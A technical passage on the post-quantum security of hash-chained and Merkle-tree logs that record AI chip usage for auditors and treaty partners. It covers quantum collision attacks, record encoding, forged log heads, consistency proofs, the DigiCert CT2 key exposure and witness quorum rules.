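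Splitting the search among 100 machines makes it only 10 times faster, because the rounds have to run one after another and a machine that stops after a thousandth of them has only about a millionth of the chance of success. The cr.yp.to blog's *Quantum algorithms to find collisions* (2017) considers an attacker who can run one round per microsecond and wants an answer within a decade. That allows 2^48 rounds, enough for one machine to search 2^96 inputs, so the attacker would need 2^160 such machines for SHA-256. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) estimates that a full preimage would take about 10^75 physical qubits, more than any astrophysical power source could run even at a milliwatt each. That estimate is for mining, where deadlines are short. An attacker with ten years would need fewer qubits, but still more than anyone could build.

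### Quantum attacks on collisions

A 256-bit hash has only 128 bits of security against collisions even without quantum computers, because an ordinary computer finds a collision in about 2^128 steps. *Cost analysis of hash collisions* (Bernstein, 2009) shows that applying Grover's algorithm directly to pairs of inputs also takes about 2^128 evaluations, so it gains nothing. TrustFabric's post makes the common mistake of presenting Grover's algorithm as a faster way to find collisions, one that cuts a 256-bit hash to 128 bits of security. This mistake is harmless for a 256-bit hash but dangerous for a short one, because a designer who believed it would expect a 128-bit hash to be safe until quantum computers arrive, although it already has only 64 bits of security against collisions.

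Brassard, Høyer and Tapp published the best-known quantum collision attack in 1997 in *Quantum Algorithm for the Collision Problem*. For a 256-bit hash, the attacker computes and stores the hashes of about 2^85 random inputs. At least one of about 2^171 further inputs probably has the same hash as a stored input, and Grover's algorithm finds it in about 2^85 queries (evaluations of the hash).

The list makes this attack difficult. The search runs in superposition, so each query has to compare its input with the whole list, and the memory must support this. Bernstein points out that signals take time to cross a large memory. On a flat device, reaching an entry in a table of 2^85 hashes takes time proportional to the square root of the table's size, about 2^43. Over 2^85 queries, the total time comes back to 2^128. *How significant are the known collision and element distinctness quantum algorithms?*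 adds that an attacker with that much quantum hardware could get the same speed-up by dividing the hardware into separate processors and running plain Grover searches on them.

Ordinary computers make better use of such resources through parallel rho, a method van Oorschot and Wiener introduced in 1994. Doubling the number of cores halves the time needed to find a collision. Each core hashes a random input, then hashes the result, and continues until it reaches a value that begins with a fixed number of zeros. It reports only that value, its starting point and the number of steps. If two cores reach the same value, they follow the same path from then on and report the same end point. The attacker then reruns both paths to find the two different inputs that produced the first shared value, and these are a collision.

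A later quantum algorithm, presented in *An efficient quantum collision search algorithm and implications on symmetric cryptography* (Naya-Plasencia, Schrottenloher and Chailloux, 2018), avoids the huge quantum memory. It shortens the list of stored hashes by keeping only those that begin with many zeros. The attack takes about 2^102 steps on one small quantum processor and stores about 2^51 hashes in ordinary memory.

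| Attack on SHA-256 | Finds | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Preimage | 2^128 | One quantum processor |
| Brassard–Høyer–Tapp | Collision | 2^85 queries | 2^85 entries of quantum-accessible memory |
| Naya-Plasencia and colleagues | Collision | 2^102 | One quantum processor, 2^51 entries of ordinary memory |
| Parallel rho | Collision | 2^77 | 2^51 ordinary cores |
| Parallel rho | Collision | 2^64 | 2^64 ordinary cores |
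| Parallel rho | Collision | 2^43 | 2^85 ordinary cores |

The third and fourth rows favour the ordinary machine by a factor of about 2^25. Even if a core that computes hashes cost a thousand times as much as a memory cell that stores one, the same budget would buy 2^41 cores, which would find a collision in about 2^87 steps. The two sides disagreed about a parallel version of the quantum algorithm. Its designers reported a product of time and memory that comes to 2^123 for a 256-bit hash, below the 2^128 of parallel rho. The cr.yp.to blog recalculated the product with the ordinary memory included and got 2^133. The quantum algorithm would look better if ordinary memory were nearly free, but memory would not be nearly free at these sizes.

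Kudelski Security's *Defeating Quantum Algorithms with Hash Functions* (2017) concludes that a quantum computer will not help find collisions. Bernstein's own claim covers only known algorithms. A better one could exist, but according to Bonnetain, Loyer and colleagues (2025), the known quantum algorithms for finding a single collision already match the proven minimum number of queries. For a random 256-bit function, that minimum is about 2^85, however much memory is available.

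The size of the log barely helps an intruder. A year's log contains about 2^29 records, and a second preimage for any one of them is enough. This reduces the work on ordinary computers from 2^256 to 2^227. On a quantum computer, a variant of the algorithm by Naya-Plasencia and colleagues reduces it from 2^128 to about 2^123.

### When the operator shows only one version

The collision argument requires somebody to obtain both versions of the log, but a careful operator would show only one. The argument still works against ordinary computers. If the operator's program could fit either version to a published head on request, one could run it twice from the same starting point, requesting a different version each time, and obtain a collision. Running it twice fails for a quantum program, because reading the first answer disturbs the state the program started from.

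A commitment fixes a value now for its owner to reveal later, as a log head does. In *Computationally binding quantum commitments* (2015), Dominique Unruh showed that collision resistance is not always enough to make the usual hash-based commitments binding on an owner with a quantum computer. The counterexample depends on an artificial black box that all parties can query, so it is not an attack on any real hash function.

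As a remedy, Unruh defined a property stronger than collision resistance, called "collapsing". The attacker prepares a superposition of inputs that all have the same hash. Someone else then either measures the input, which reduces the superposition to a single input, or leaves it alone. The hash is collapsing if no feasible quantum attacker can tell which happened. A collapsing hash is also collision-resistant, because an attacker with two colliding inputs could put both in superposition and guess correctly three times out of four whether the input was measured.

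In an auditor's spot check, the operator publishes a root, the auditor names a record, and the operator reveals it. *On the Necessity of Collapsing for Post-Quantum and Quantum Commitments* describes a simple protocol of this kind that is secure against quantum attackers if and only if its hash is collapsing. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021) proves that if a Merkle tree's hash is collision-resistant against quantum attackers, nobody can open one position in the tree to two different values, and that if the hash is collapsing, so is the tree.

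Designers who want a collapsing hash function need not abandon the standard ones. Unruh conjectured that SHA-3 is collapsing and proved that an ideal random function is. *Classical Proofs for the Quantum Collapsing Property of Classical Hash Functions* reports that Unruh also proved that the block-by-block construction used in SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256 and SHA-384, is collapsing if the function applied to each block is. This result is evidence that SHA-2 is collapsing but does not prove it. Collision resistance is also unproven for every hash function in common use.

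### Security theorems for a hash-chained log

Kao applies these ideas to a complete log of AI workloads. Each job produces a record with eight 32-byte fields, mostly hashes of data such as the model, code, input and output, followed by a signature. A hash chain links the records. Kao's attacker has a quantum computer, can copy, delete, reorder or insert stored records, and can ask the honest system to log events of the attacker's choice. The attacker can't extract the signing key, which Kao assumes stays inside trusted hardware.

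Kao proves three bounds on the attacker's chance of success, written here in words:

```
forge a record for an event that never occurred
      <=  forge a signature  +  find a collision

make one record fit two different events
      <=  find a collision

make two different logs end in the same chain value
      <=  find a collision
```

Only the first bound depends on the signature. Once someone can forge the log's signatures, the first term of that bound may be close to 1, so the bound no longer limits anything. The proofs of the other two don't use the signature, so both guarantees still hold. The third theorem, which Kao calls non-equivocation, covers only logs with the same head, so it does not rule out a split view with two different heads.

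Kao's theorems assume that the hash is an ideal random function that the attacker can query in superposition, that the signature scheme resists quantum attackers, and that different events produce different encodings. The first assumption is a standard simplification that no real function meets exactly. Two of the proofs also need slightly more than Kao states. The third proof omits the case where the two logs differ in length and the longer chain returns to its start value. Numbering the records rules this case out. The first proof counts a second valid signature on an already signed message as a forgery, but the usual definition of a secure signature scheme does not, so the theorem needs a scheme that is "strongly" unforgeable. ECDSA is not, since anyone can turn a valid signature into another by changing the sign of one of its two numbers. This alone would not change what a record says.

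Kao leaves logs built on Merkle trees as an open problem. The result in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* solves part of it, because an operator who cannot open one position in the tree to two different values cannot replace a record without changing the root.

### Lessons from MD5 and SHA-1

All of these estimates assume that the attacker knows no weakness in the hash itself. MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions, failed because they had weaknesses that ordinary computers could exploit. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced collisions in MD5 in 2004. By 2008, researchers had used MD5 collisions to create a false certificate authority that web browsers would trust. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft signature made in a similar way. In 2017, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

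In the most damaging of these attacks, the attacker chooses the beginnings of two messages and computes an ending for each so that both messages have the same hash. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin did this for SHA-1 with about $75,000 of rented computing. An operator could use the same method on a log that relied on SHA-1. The operator would write one beginning that describes an idle chip and another that describes a busy one, then put the computed endings in a free-text field such as a job description.

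Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either function. An intruder still can't alter an honest record in an old MD5 log, but the operator who wrote that log could have prepared two versions of any record. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* makes the same distinction for signatures, because one type of hash-based signature stays safe when collisions become easy and fails only if preimages become easy too. A usage log is unsafe once collisions are easy, because the operator is one of the attackers it must guard against.

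SHA-2 has held up much better. SHA-256 mixes each block in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer. In 2013 Florian Mendel and colleagues described a collision attack on 31 steps that needed too much computation to run. Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and colleagues produced the first actual 31-step collision in 2024, but they had not extended the attack to more steps. Quantum computers would allow attacks on more steps, because they make some less likely patterns worth searching for. In 2021 Akinori Hosoyamada and Yu Sasaki described quantum collision attacks on 38 steps of SHA-256 and on 39 of the 80 steps of SHA-512, on which SHA-384 is based.

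Some parties may know of stronger attacks than those published. The US agencies that announced new cryptographic discoveries on 2 December did not name the algorithms, so the public cannot rule out that a hash function is among them. A cautious operator, or an auditor who sets the rules, can build two trees over the same records, one with SHA-256 and one with SHA3-256, which has a quite different internal design. Changing a record without changing either root would then require collisions in both functions. This adds a second root to every log head and a second set of hashes to every proof.

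### SHA-256, SHA-384 and shortened hashes

By every published estimate, SHA-256 is long enough for a usage log. Kao uses it. Yeniaras and Karimov (2026) also keep it for the hash chain in *QCIVET*, a system for auditing computations that run partly on quantum processors, and treat post-quantum signatures as a separate upgrade.

The NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite, the list of approved algorithms for US national security systems, requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 rather than SHA-256. With SHA-384, finding a collision takes about 2^192 steps on an ordinary computer. Even with unlimited, instant quantum memory, a quantum collision search would need at least 2^128 queries, compared with 2^85 for a 256-bit hash. The extra overhead is small. In the running example, an inclusion proof after one year grows from 928 to 1,392 bytes, and a year of roots grows from 17 to 25 megabytes. There is good reason to use SHA-384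 for a new log that must last for decades, unless its chips have hardware support only for SHA-256.

Shortening the hash is a serious mistake. Suppose the operator proposes keeping only the first 128 bits of each SHA-256 hash, which would halve the size of every proof. Finding two records that agree in those 128 bits takes about 2^64 hash computations. If each of the operator's 10,000 chips can compute ten billion hashes a second, the data centre can find a collision in under three days. The same machines would need about 10^17 years to find a collision in the full 256 bits. Dallaire-Demers puts the Bitcoin network's difficulty in January 2025 at about 2^79 attempts per block, and a block takes ten minutes on average. At that rate the network makes 2^64 attempts in about a fiftieth of a second.

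SHA-384 runs SHA-512 with different starting values and drops the last 128 bits of the output. This shortening is safe because 384 bits remain. Security depends on the length of the value that the log stores and the auditor compares, so the auditor should check that no part of the system, such as a database index or a compact proof format, replaces full hashes with shorter ones.

### Prefixes and record encoding

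An operator can sometimes produce two logs with the same head without finding a collision. In the four-record tree, a to d were the hashes of the records, p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d) and root = H(p, q). If the log hashes records and inner nodes the same way, the 64 bytes of a followed by b can also pass as a single record, and so can those of c followed by d. A log of these two records has the same root as the original log of four.

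An operator could exploit this by logging a 64-byte record that looks like random data, such as an encrypted job label. In fact it consists of the hashes of two other records that the operator has kept secret. Later the operator can reveal those two and prove that they were under the root all along. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, prevents this by adding a different first byte in each case:

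```
leaf = H(0x00, record)
node = H(0x01, left, right)
```

The input to a record's hash then always begins with 0 and the input to a node's hash with 1, so passing off a record as a node, or a node as a record, would require a collision.

The rule for handling an odd number of records can also let two different lists share a root. Bitcoin's Merkle tree pairs the last hash with itself when it has no partner, so a list of three items has the same root as a list that repeats the third. In 2012 Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw that let attackers use this to make a node reject a valid block. A usage log should carry the unpaired hash up to the next level unchanged, as Certificate Transparency does, and include the number of records in the log head.

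Records need an unambiguous encoding for the same reason. If a log joins a chip's number to its percentage of use with nothing between them, chip 42 at 0 per cent and chip 4 at 20 per cent both become "420" and have the same hash, however strong the hash function. A log can avoid this by giving fields a fixed length, as Kao's layout does with 32 bytes for every field, or by writing each field's length before its contents.

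Each event must also have only one valid encoding. If one program writes 90 per cent as "0.9" and another as "0.90", a correct record fails its check, and a dishonest operator can blame a real mismatch on formatting. The specification should fix the order of the fields, the number format, the time zone and the text encoding. The auditor should hash the exact bytes received and reject any record that departs from the specification. The encoding should also name the log, so that nobody can present a record from one log as part of another, and the hash function, so that the operator can later renew the log with a stronger hash.

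The random value that prevents outsiders from guessing a record can also make collisions harder to prepare. If the chip picks it after the operator has supplied all other data, the operator cannot search for a colliding pair in advance and has to find a second preimage instead. The value should come first in the record, because SHA-2 processes its input in order, and two records that collide in their earlier blocks usually still collide when the same data follows in both. This protection depends on trustworthy firmware. An operator who can forge the chip maker's signature can also choose the random value, so the log still needs a collision-resistant hash.

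## What someone who can forge a log head can do

With a collision-resistant hash, an operator who changes an old record has to change the log head too, so protecting millions of records is reduced to protecting one short head. The hash can't protect the head itself, so most logs sign it. Someone who can forge that signature can change an old record and sign a new head that matches.

A log needs a signed head even if every record is signed, because the signatures on the remaining records stay valid when the operator deletes or reorders records. A draft specification published through the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, addresses this problem for logs run by the producer of the records, which might be an operator of AI chips. The producer signs a small checkpoint that commits to the log's whole history.

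### The parts of a signed log head

Two transparency log formats show what such a head contains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the first. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, part of a set of open cryptographic specifications called C2SP, defines the second, a few lines of plain text called a checkpoint.

| Part | Certificate Transparency 2.0 | C2SP checkpoint |
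|---|---|---|
| Name of the log | An identifier, outside the signed part | First line |
| Number of records | Included | Second line |
| Root | Included | Third line |
| Time | Milliseconds since the start of 1970 | None |
| What the signature covers | Time, number of records, root and any extensions | The three lines, and extra lines in some signature formats |

After 30 days, a checkpoint for the 10,000-chip data centre might look like this:

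```
compute-log.example/site-7
43200000
(the root, written as 44 characters)

— compute-log.example/site-7 (key ID and signature)
```

In the Certificate Transparency format, the signature doesn't cover the log's identifier, so only the key links a head to its log. The specification therefore forbids two logs from sharing a key.

The checkpoint does not include a time, which matters more for a usage log than for a list of certificates. A designer might put the date on an extra line below the root. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* advises against extra lines because people who monitor the log cannot check them. The post-quantum signature format it recommends, based on ML-DSA-44, does not cover these lines, so anyone could change the date without invalidating the signature. Writing the time into a record is safer because the root covers it.

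### Rewriting a record from thirty days ago

Suppose the data centre has kept its log for 30 days. The log holds 43.2 million records, and the operator has published 43,200 heads. On the first day, chip 42 took part in a forbidden training run, and one of its records lists it as 90 per cent busy. The operator now has a quantum computer and wants to change that record to "idle".

1. The operator writes the new record and signs it with chip 42's private key, which it has recovered from the public key.
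2. It rebuilds the Merkle tree with the new record in place of the old one.
3. It computes a new root for every head published since that record and signs each one with its original date.
4. It adds signatures from the witnesses and the timestamping service, whose keys it has also recovered.

Rebuilding the whole tree takes 43.2 million hashes for the records and one fewer for the inner nodes, about 86 million in total. According to bench.cr.yp.to, a benchmark site for cryptographic software, one core of a Raspberry Pi 5 hobby computer needs about 279 clock cycles to compute the SHA-256 hash of 64 bytes. At 2.4 GHz, 86 million such hashes take 10 seconds. Longer records take more time, but the same site lists a recent Intel core at about two cycles per byte, so records of a kilobyte each would add less than a minute. If an operator saved the tree's inner hashes and alters one record, it needs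 only 27 new hashes for the latest head, one for the record and 26 for the nodes above it.

Recovering the keys takes the most effort, but the operator has to recover each key only once and can do so before choosing which records to change.

In this example the operator keeps the log, so it already holds the key that signs the heads and could have signed a second version of any head without a quantum computer. Before the break, that would have been risky, because anyone with both versions could prove that the operator had cheated. The operator also could not have produced the witnesses' signatures or, without access to the chip's key, chip 42's signature. If an independent firm keeps the log instead, the operator has to recover that firm's key as well.

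An auditor who arrives on day 30 with only the public keys will find nothing wrong, because each check compares one part of the forgery with another. The new record has a valid chip signature, and its inclusion proof leads to the published root. Every forged head is consistent with the one before it. The heads' dates are in order, and the witnesses appear to have approved every head.

### How a consistency proof works

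But an auditor who has an authentic head from day 29 can demand a consistency proof between that head and the new one. Crosby and Wallach showed how to make these proofs short in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), and called them incremental proofs. Certificate Transparency uses almost the same Merkle tree design as theirs.

When a log grows from two records to four, the old root becomes an inner node of the new tree, and one extra hash links the two roots. Growth from three records to seven is harder. Let a to g be the hashes of records 1 to 7:

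```
3 records:   p = H(a, b)
             root3 = H(p, c)

7 records:   p = H(a, b)    q = H(c, d)    r = H(e, f)
             s = H(p, q)    t = H(r, g)
             root7 = H(s, t)
```

Record 3 had no partner at first, so its hash c was combined directly with p. Once record 4 arrives, c pairs with d instead, and the old root no longer appears anywhere in the tree. The auditor holds root3 and receives root7. To link them, the operator sends four hashes, c, d, p and t, and the auditor checks them as follows:

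1. Compute H(p, c) and compare it with root3. If they match, p and c are the hashes from the old tree, since a different pair with the same result would be a collision.
2. Compute q = H(c, d).
3. Compute s = H(p, q).
4. Compute H(s, t) and compare it with root7.

The auditor used the same p and c to compute both roots, so the first three records are the same, and in the same order, in both trees. The auditor did not need to see any of the seven records. The single hash t stands for records 5 to 7.

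Suppose the operator alters record 2, which changes b and p and produces a forged root7. If the operator sends the original p, the first comparison succeeds, but the second fails because the computed root is the genuine root7, not the forged one. If it sends the altered p, the first comparison fails. To pass both, it would need a hash collision.

The auditor's check uses the sizes of the two trees. The number of records fixes a tree's shape, which determines which hashes the auditor combines at each step and on which side each one goes. An operator therefore can't choose a shape that makes a false proof work.

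According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a tree of n records needs at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes. For 43.2 million records, that is at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. A hash chain has no comparably short proof, so the same check between day 29 and day 30 would take about 46 megabytes of hashes.

The proofs are also quick to produce. On a dual-core desktop computer from 2007, Crosby and Wallach generated 10,000 to 18,000 proofs a second for recent parts of a log with 80 million events. At that speed, proofs for a day's 1,440 heads would take less than a second. Signing took up 83 per cent of the time their system needed to add an event.

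Crosby and Wallach assumed that attackers could neither find hash collisions nor forge signatures. The second assumption fails after the break, but a proof that two log heads are consistent does not depend on it. They point out that the proof needs no signature, because it either demonstrates consistency or does not.

### Comparing the forgery with an older head

The auditor's log head from the end of day 29 covers 41.76 million records, including the original record from chip 42. The forged head covers 43.2 million records, including the altered version of that record. When the auditor asks for a consistency proof between the two heads, the operator cannot produce a valid one, no matter how many signatures it can forge.

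The failure shows that something changed before the end of day 29, but not which record. An auditor who has kept all 43,200 heads and has a full copy of the altered records can compute the root that the altered log would have had at the time of each head. Heads from before the first altered record still match and all later ones fail, so a binary search finds the first failure in at most 16 comparisons. The first altered record is among the roughly 1,000 added in the minute before that head.

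Records that arrived after the last authentic head have no such protection. If the auditor stores one head at the end of each day, the operator can rewrite up to a day's records before the auditor stores the next head. It can also show someone a head at 08:00, roll the log back, and publish a different history by midnight, and the midnight heads will still be consistent with each other. Crosby and Wallach call this forking the log, and conclude that every head must have some chance of being checked against a later one. An auditor who cannot store every head should keep a random selection and not tell the operator which ones.

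The operator might respond to a failed check by claiming that the auditor's head is forged. The auditor knows this is false because it received that head on day 29 and has kept it safe since, but a treaty partner who was not there cannot tell. Before signatures could be forged, the operator's signature on the old head would have settled the dispute. Laurie and colleagues rely on signatures for this purpose, so that a log's operator cannot deny misbehavior. Now, unless there is independent proof of the old head's date, others can trust it only as much as they trust the auditor's record-keeping.

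Web browsers may soon rely on stored heads in a similar way. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) proposes that browsers receive selected tree hashes through background updates, once someone has checked the signatures on them. A website can then prove its identity with a certificate that contains an inclusion proof leading to one of those hashes instead of the issuer's signature. A browser that has missed the updates needs an ordinary signed certificate. An auditor with no stored head would also have to rely on a signature, which no longer helps after the break.

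### Adding false records and framing an honest operator

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one, but not who extended it. A forger can add records to a Merkle tree without having the earlier ones. They need only the tree's size and some inner hashes, at most 26 for a log of this size, and they can work out the hashes from the inclusion proof for the newest record. An outsider could start from the operator's genuine head, append 1,000 invented records with forged chip signatures, and sign the new root in the operator's name. An auditor would find this false head consistent with every genuine head from before the outsider's addition.

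Suppose a rival government wants to accuse an honest operator of secret training. It appends records that show the chips busy when the operator's real log shows them idle, then forges a signed head for the altered log. The two heads cover the same number of records but have different roots, and both carry valid signatures. Before signatures could be forged, such a pair would have been conclusive evidence that the operator had lied to someone. TrustFabric warns of this kind of sabotage in transparency logs, where clients could not tell the forged head from the real one and would treat the honest log as misbehaving.

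A cruder attack needs no records. The outsider can put 32 random bytes where the root should be, add a plausible record count and sign the result. An auditor can detect this by asking for the records behind each head, which only the honest operator can supply. Asking for a consistency proof from an earlier stored head would also expose the random root. Neither test works against an outsider who has built a full set of false records on top of the genuine log. To tell which version is genuine, the auditor then needs evidence beyond the signatures, such as a head received directly from the operator at the time or power readings from the data centre.

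The same uncertainty helps a guilty operator, which can sign two conflicting heads and blame a forger for one of them. Auditors' rules should therefore change once the signature scheme is broken. If auditors automatically rejected any log with two conflicting signed heads, any forger could shut down an honest log, but ignoring such conflicts would let operators cheat freely. Auditors should instead investigate a conflict without treating it as proof of who caused it.

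### Cutting records from the end

An operator may prefer to remove recent records instead of altering old ones. Suppose it began a forbidden run at the start of day 29. On day 30 it hands over the genuine head from the end of day 28 and says the log stops there. That head's signature is valid, and the 40.32 million records it covers are all correct. If the head has no date, as in the checkpoint format, the operator doesn't need to forge anything.

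Certificate Transparency limits the trick by requiring recent heads. A log must not hand out a head older than a fixed maximum delay, and if no new entries arrive in that period, it must sign the same root again with a new time. A usage log could adopt the same rule, so even an idle data centre would produce fresh heads. But an operator with the log keeper's key can sign the old root with a current time. If witnesses or a timestamping service must also approve the head, the operator needs to forge their signatures too.

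An auditor who stored the head from day 29 would see that the log had shrunk from 41.76 million records to 40.32 million. No consistency proof can link a larger log to a smaller later one. The auditor could also compare the count with the 1.44 million records that 10,000 chips should produce each day. To match that count, the operator would have to replace the missing records with false idle ones and forge the chips' signatures on them. Even then, the auditor could use the stored head to detect replaced records from day 29, but not from day 30.

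A permanently closed log also needs protection against additions. Laurie and colleagues require its final signed head to be published as one of the log's parameters, so that clients can detect any later entries. The log keeper can then destroy the private key. Once an attacker can recover that key from the public key, destroying it no longer helps. The final head still protects the log for everyone who already has a reliable copy of that head.

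### The exposure of DigiCert's CT2 key

Transparency log operators have already had to deal with a signing key that someone else might hold. In May 2020 an attacker broke into servers behind CT2, a Certificate Transparency log run by the certificate company DigiCert, through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing groups of servers. Salt's control server had to be reachable from the public internet because of how Salt worked when DigiCert set up the log, and because the hosting provider did not yet offer private networking (Rowley, 2020, *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*). The flaw let anyone send commands to the control server without logging in, including a request for the log's private key.

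DigiCert doubted that the attacker had taken the key. The attacker was running other services on the machines, made little effort to hide, and did not seem to realise that they had access to the key. But DigiCert could not rule out the theft, so it assumed that the key had been taken. It stopped the log from accepting new entries on 3 May, the day it discovered the attack. According to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the company had intended CT2 to stop signing on 1 May, the day before the break-in, but had postponed this after industry feedback.

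CT2 used the key mainly to sign promises. When an issuer submits a certificate, the log returns a signed, dated promise to add it to the tree. Chrome accepted a certificate only if it came with promises from more than one log. A thief with CT2's key could sign a promise without adding the certificate to the log, which would hide it from people looking for fraudulent certificates.

Rowley first proposed distrusting promises made after 19:00 local time on 2 May, when the attack occurred. After examining the records, Rowley moved the cut-off back to 17:00:02, the point covered by the last tree head known to be good. Promises made after then did not appear in any tree signed before the attack. The auditor uses the day 29 head in the same way, relying on a tree from before the exposure to decide which entries are safe.

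Chrome chose a different cut-off. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) announced that the browser would retire the log on 19 May and set the cut-off at 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log had stopped accepting entries. Chrome still counted promises dated before the cut-off if they were already embedded in certificates, but only as promises from a log it had once approved, and each certificate also needed at least one promise from a log that Chrome still approved. Chrome did not count promises dated after the cut-off.

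Chrome's limit came about a day after DigiCert's, so it accepted some promises made when an attacker might have had the key. When asked about this gap, O'Brien said that an earlier limit would have broken certificates without making users any safer, because the promise from another log already protected them. Removing CT2 would have caused millions of certificates to fail. A date limit also could not have stopped a thief from signing a false promise and dating it to April, so users depended on the second log for protection.

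After a quantum break, a usage log would be in a worse position than CT2 was. DigiCert knew roughly when its attack had happened because the intruder left traces on its servers. Someone who recovers a key from its public key never touches the log keeper's machines, so nobody may know where to set the cut-off. Other logs held the same information as CT2, while a data centre may have only one usage log. The break-in exposed only CT2's key, since DigiCert's other three logs ran on separate systems. A quantum computer that could forge signatures for one log could forge them for any other log with the same type of signature, including the ones that protected Chrome's users in 2020.

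## Using witnesses when their signatures can be forged

Without a second log like the one that protected Chrome's users, auditors of a usage log depend on witnesses' cosignatures. Once someone can forge the cosignatures, auditors have to rely on the log heads that witnesses stored, or compare heads with each other.

### Two valid logs with different records missing

Suppose 500 of the data centre's 10,000 chips do a training run that domestic law forbids, and another 500 do work that a treaty forbids. The operator tells the regulator and the treaty partner that it has 9,500 chips. It sends the regulator a log that omits the training run, and the treaty partner a log that omits the work the treaty forbids. After one day each log holds 1,368,000 records, exactly the number that 9,500 chips should produce.

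The operator doesn't need to forge anything. Genuine chips signed all the records, every inclusion proof leads to the head the auditor received, and each log passes its consistency checks as it grows. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes the same attack on logs of software updates, where the log keeper can hide an update by leaving its entry out of one version of the log.

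The hashes expose the split only if the two auditors compare heads. Both heads cover 1,368,000 records, but their roots differ. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* on logs of simulated AI agents' actions. They forked a log of 10,000 events at ten points. Checking one branch alone never revealed a fork, but comparing it with roots they had posted on a public blockchain revealed all ten.

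Different roots show that two versions exist, but not what each one leaves out. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found a similar limit in a formal analysis of website certificate logs. If browsers pass the heads they receive to an independent checker, the checker can catch a log keeper that shows two versions. The checker cannot determine whether a certificate issuer also misbehaved, because a head does not contain the certificates. The regulator and the treaty partner would likewise have to compare the underlying records to find the missing chips.

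### How a witness checks a log head

A witness makes this comparison in advance for all auditors. The C2SP specification *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes the exchange. Suppose a witness has cosigned the regulator's version at 1,368,000 records, and a minute later the log has grown by 950 records.

1. The log keeper sends the witness the new signed head, the size of the last head that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
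2. The witness looks up the log's name and checks the signature against the public key it has on file. It refuses if it does not know the log or if the signature is invalid.
3. It compares the old size with its own database. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has stored, so that the log keeper can send the right proof.
4. It checks the consistency proof. If the new head has the same number of records as the stored one, the two roots must be identical.
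5. If every check succeeds, the witness saves the new head and then returns a cosignature that includes the time.

If the operator now submits the treaty partner's version, the witness refuses to cosign it. At 1,368,000 records the root is wrong, and at any larger size the consistency proof fails. The witness may keep the failed request as possible evidence of cheating.

The witness has to check and save each head as a single operation. Otherwise an operator could submit a larger and a smaller head at the same time, and the witness might cosign the larger one but save the smaller one last. The operator could then extend the smaller head with different records and get a second cosignature.

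A witness that has never seen a log accepts its first head without proof, so its cosignature isn't evidence about earlier versions. A post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a free software project for transparency logs, breaks a cosignature into three claims: the witness saw this tree published by this log, the tree was the newest the witness had seen at the stated time, and the tree contains every record the witness had previously cosigned for that log.

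The time in a cosignature matters because an operator can also mislead an auditor with old heads. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes a log that shows one party only its early heads while others accept newer ones. Nobody can prove misbehaviour afterwards, because every head is genuine and the witnesses followed the rules. A dated cosignature lets the auditor reject an old head, as long as nobody can forge the cosignature.

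### From collective signing to today's witnesses

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed witnesses as an improvement on gossip, in which users and servers exchange log heads and look for conflicts later. An attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block gossip. Cosignatures arrive with the head, so the victim can check them without contacting anyone else. The attacker must then either obtain enough witnesses' keys or show the false head to an honest witness.

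The CoSi system combines the cosignatures of thousands of witnesses into one elliptic-curve signature, typically under 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,192 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. This compactness would help a quantum attacker, because the recipient checks the combined signature against a single public key made from the witnesses' keys. An attacker could recover the matching private key with one successful use of Shor's algorithm, no matter how many witnesses had taken part. According to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* (2026), no post-quantum scheme yet produces combined signatures whose size stays constant as the group grows.

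Far fewer witnesses operate today, and they sign separately. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers that Google's TrustFabric team designed and gave to custodians. The post treats them as one "reputational unit". A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list explains that people at Google choose the custodians and control the software updates. An auditor should therefore count all 15 devices as one witness.

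Most other witnesses are for testing. Google lists one for development and one for staging (the last stage of testing before production), and is still preparing a production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, but gives no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a staging witness that runs the latest development version of its software and may well have bugs.

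*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a set of rules for using Sigsum in production. The rules name two logs and three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges is a weakness.

### Why "three of five" fails

Rudberg gives "three out of five" as an example of a quorum rule, which sets how many cosignatures a head needs before anyone accepts it. The rule works if all five witnesses are honest, because any two groups of three share at least one member, and an honest witness never cosigns two conflicting heads.

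A single dishonest witness is enough to defeat this rule. The operator shows one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness cosigns both. Each version then has three cosignatures. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, derive the number of cosignatures needed to prevent this. For N witnesses, of which up to F are dishonest, their formula is equivalent to:

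```
Q = (N + F + 1) / 2, rounded up
```

Two groups of Q witnesses then share more than F members, so at least one shared member is honest. With five witnesses and one dishonest member, Q is 4.

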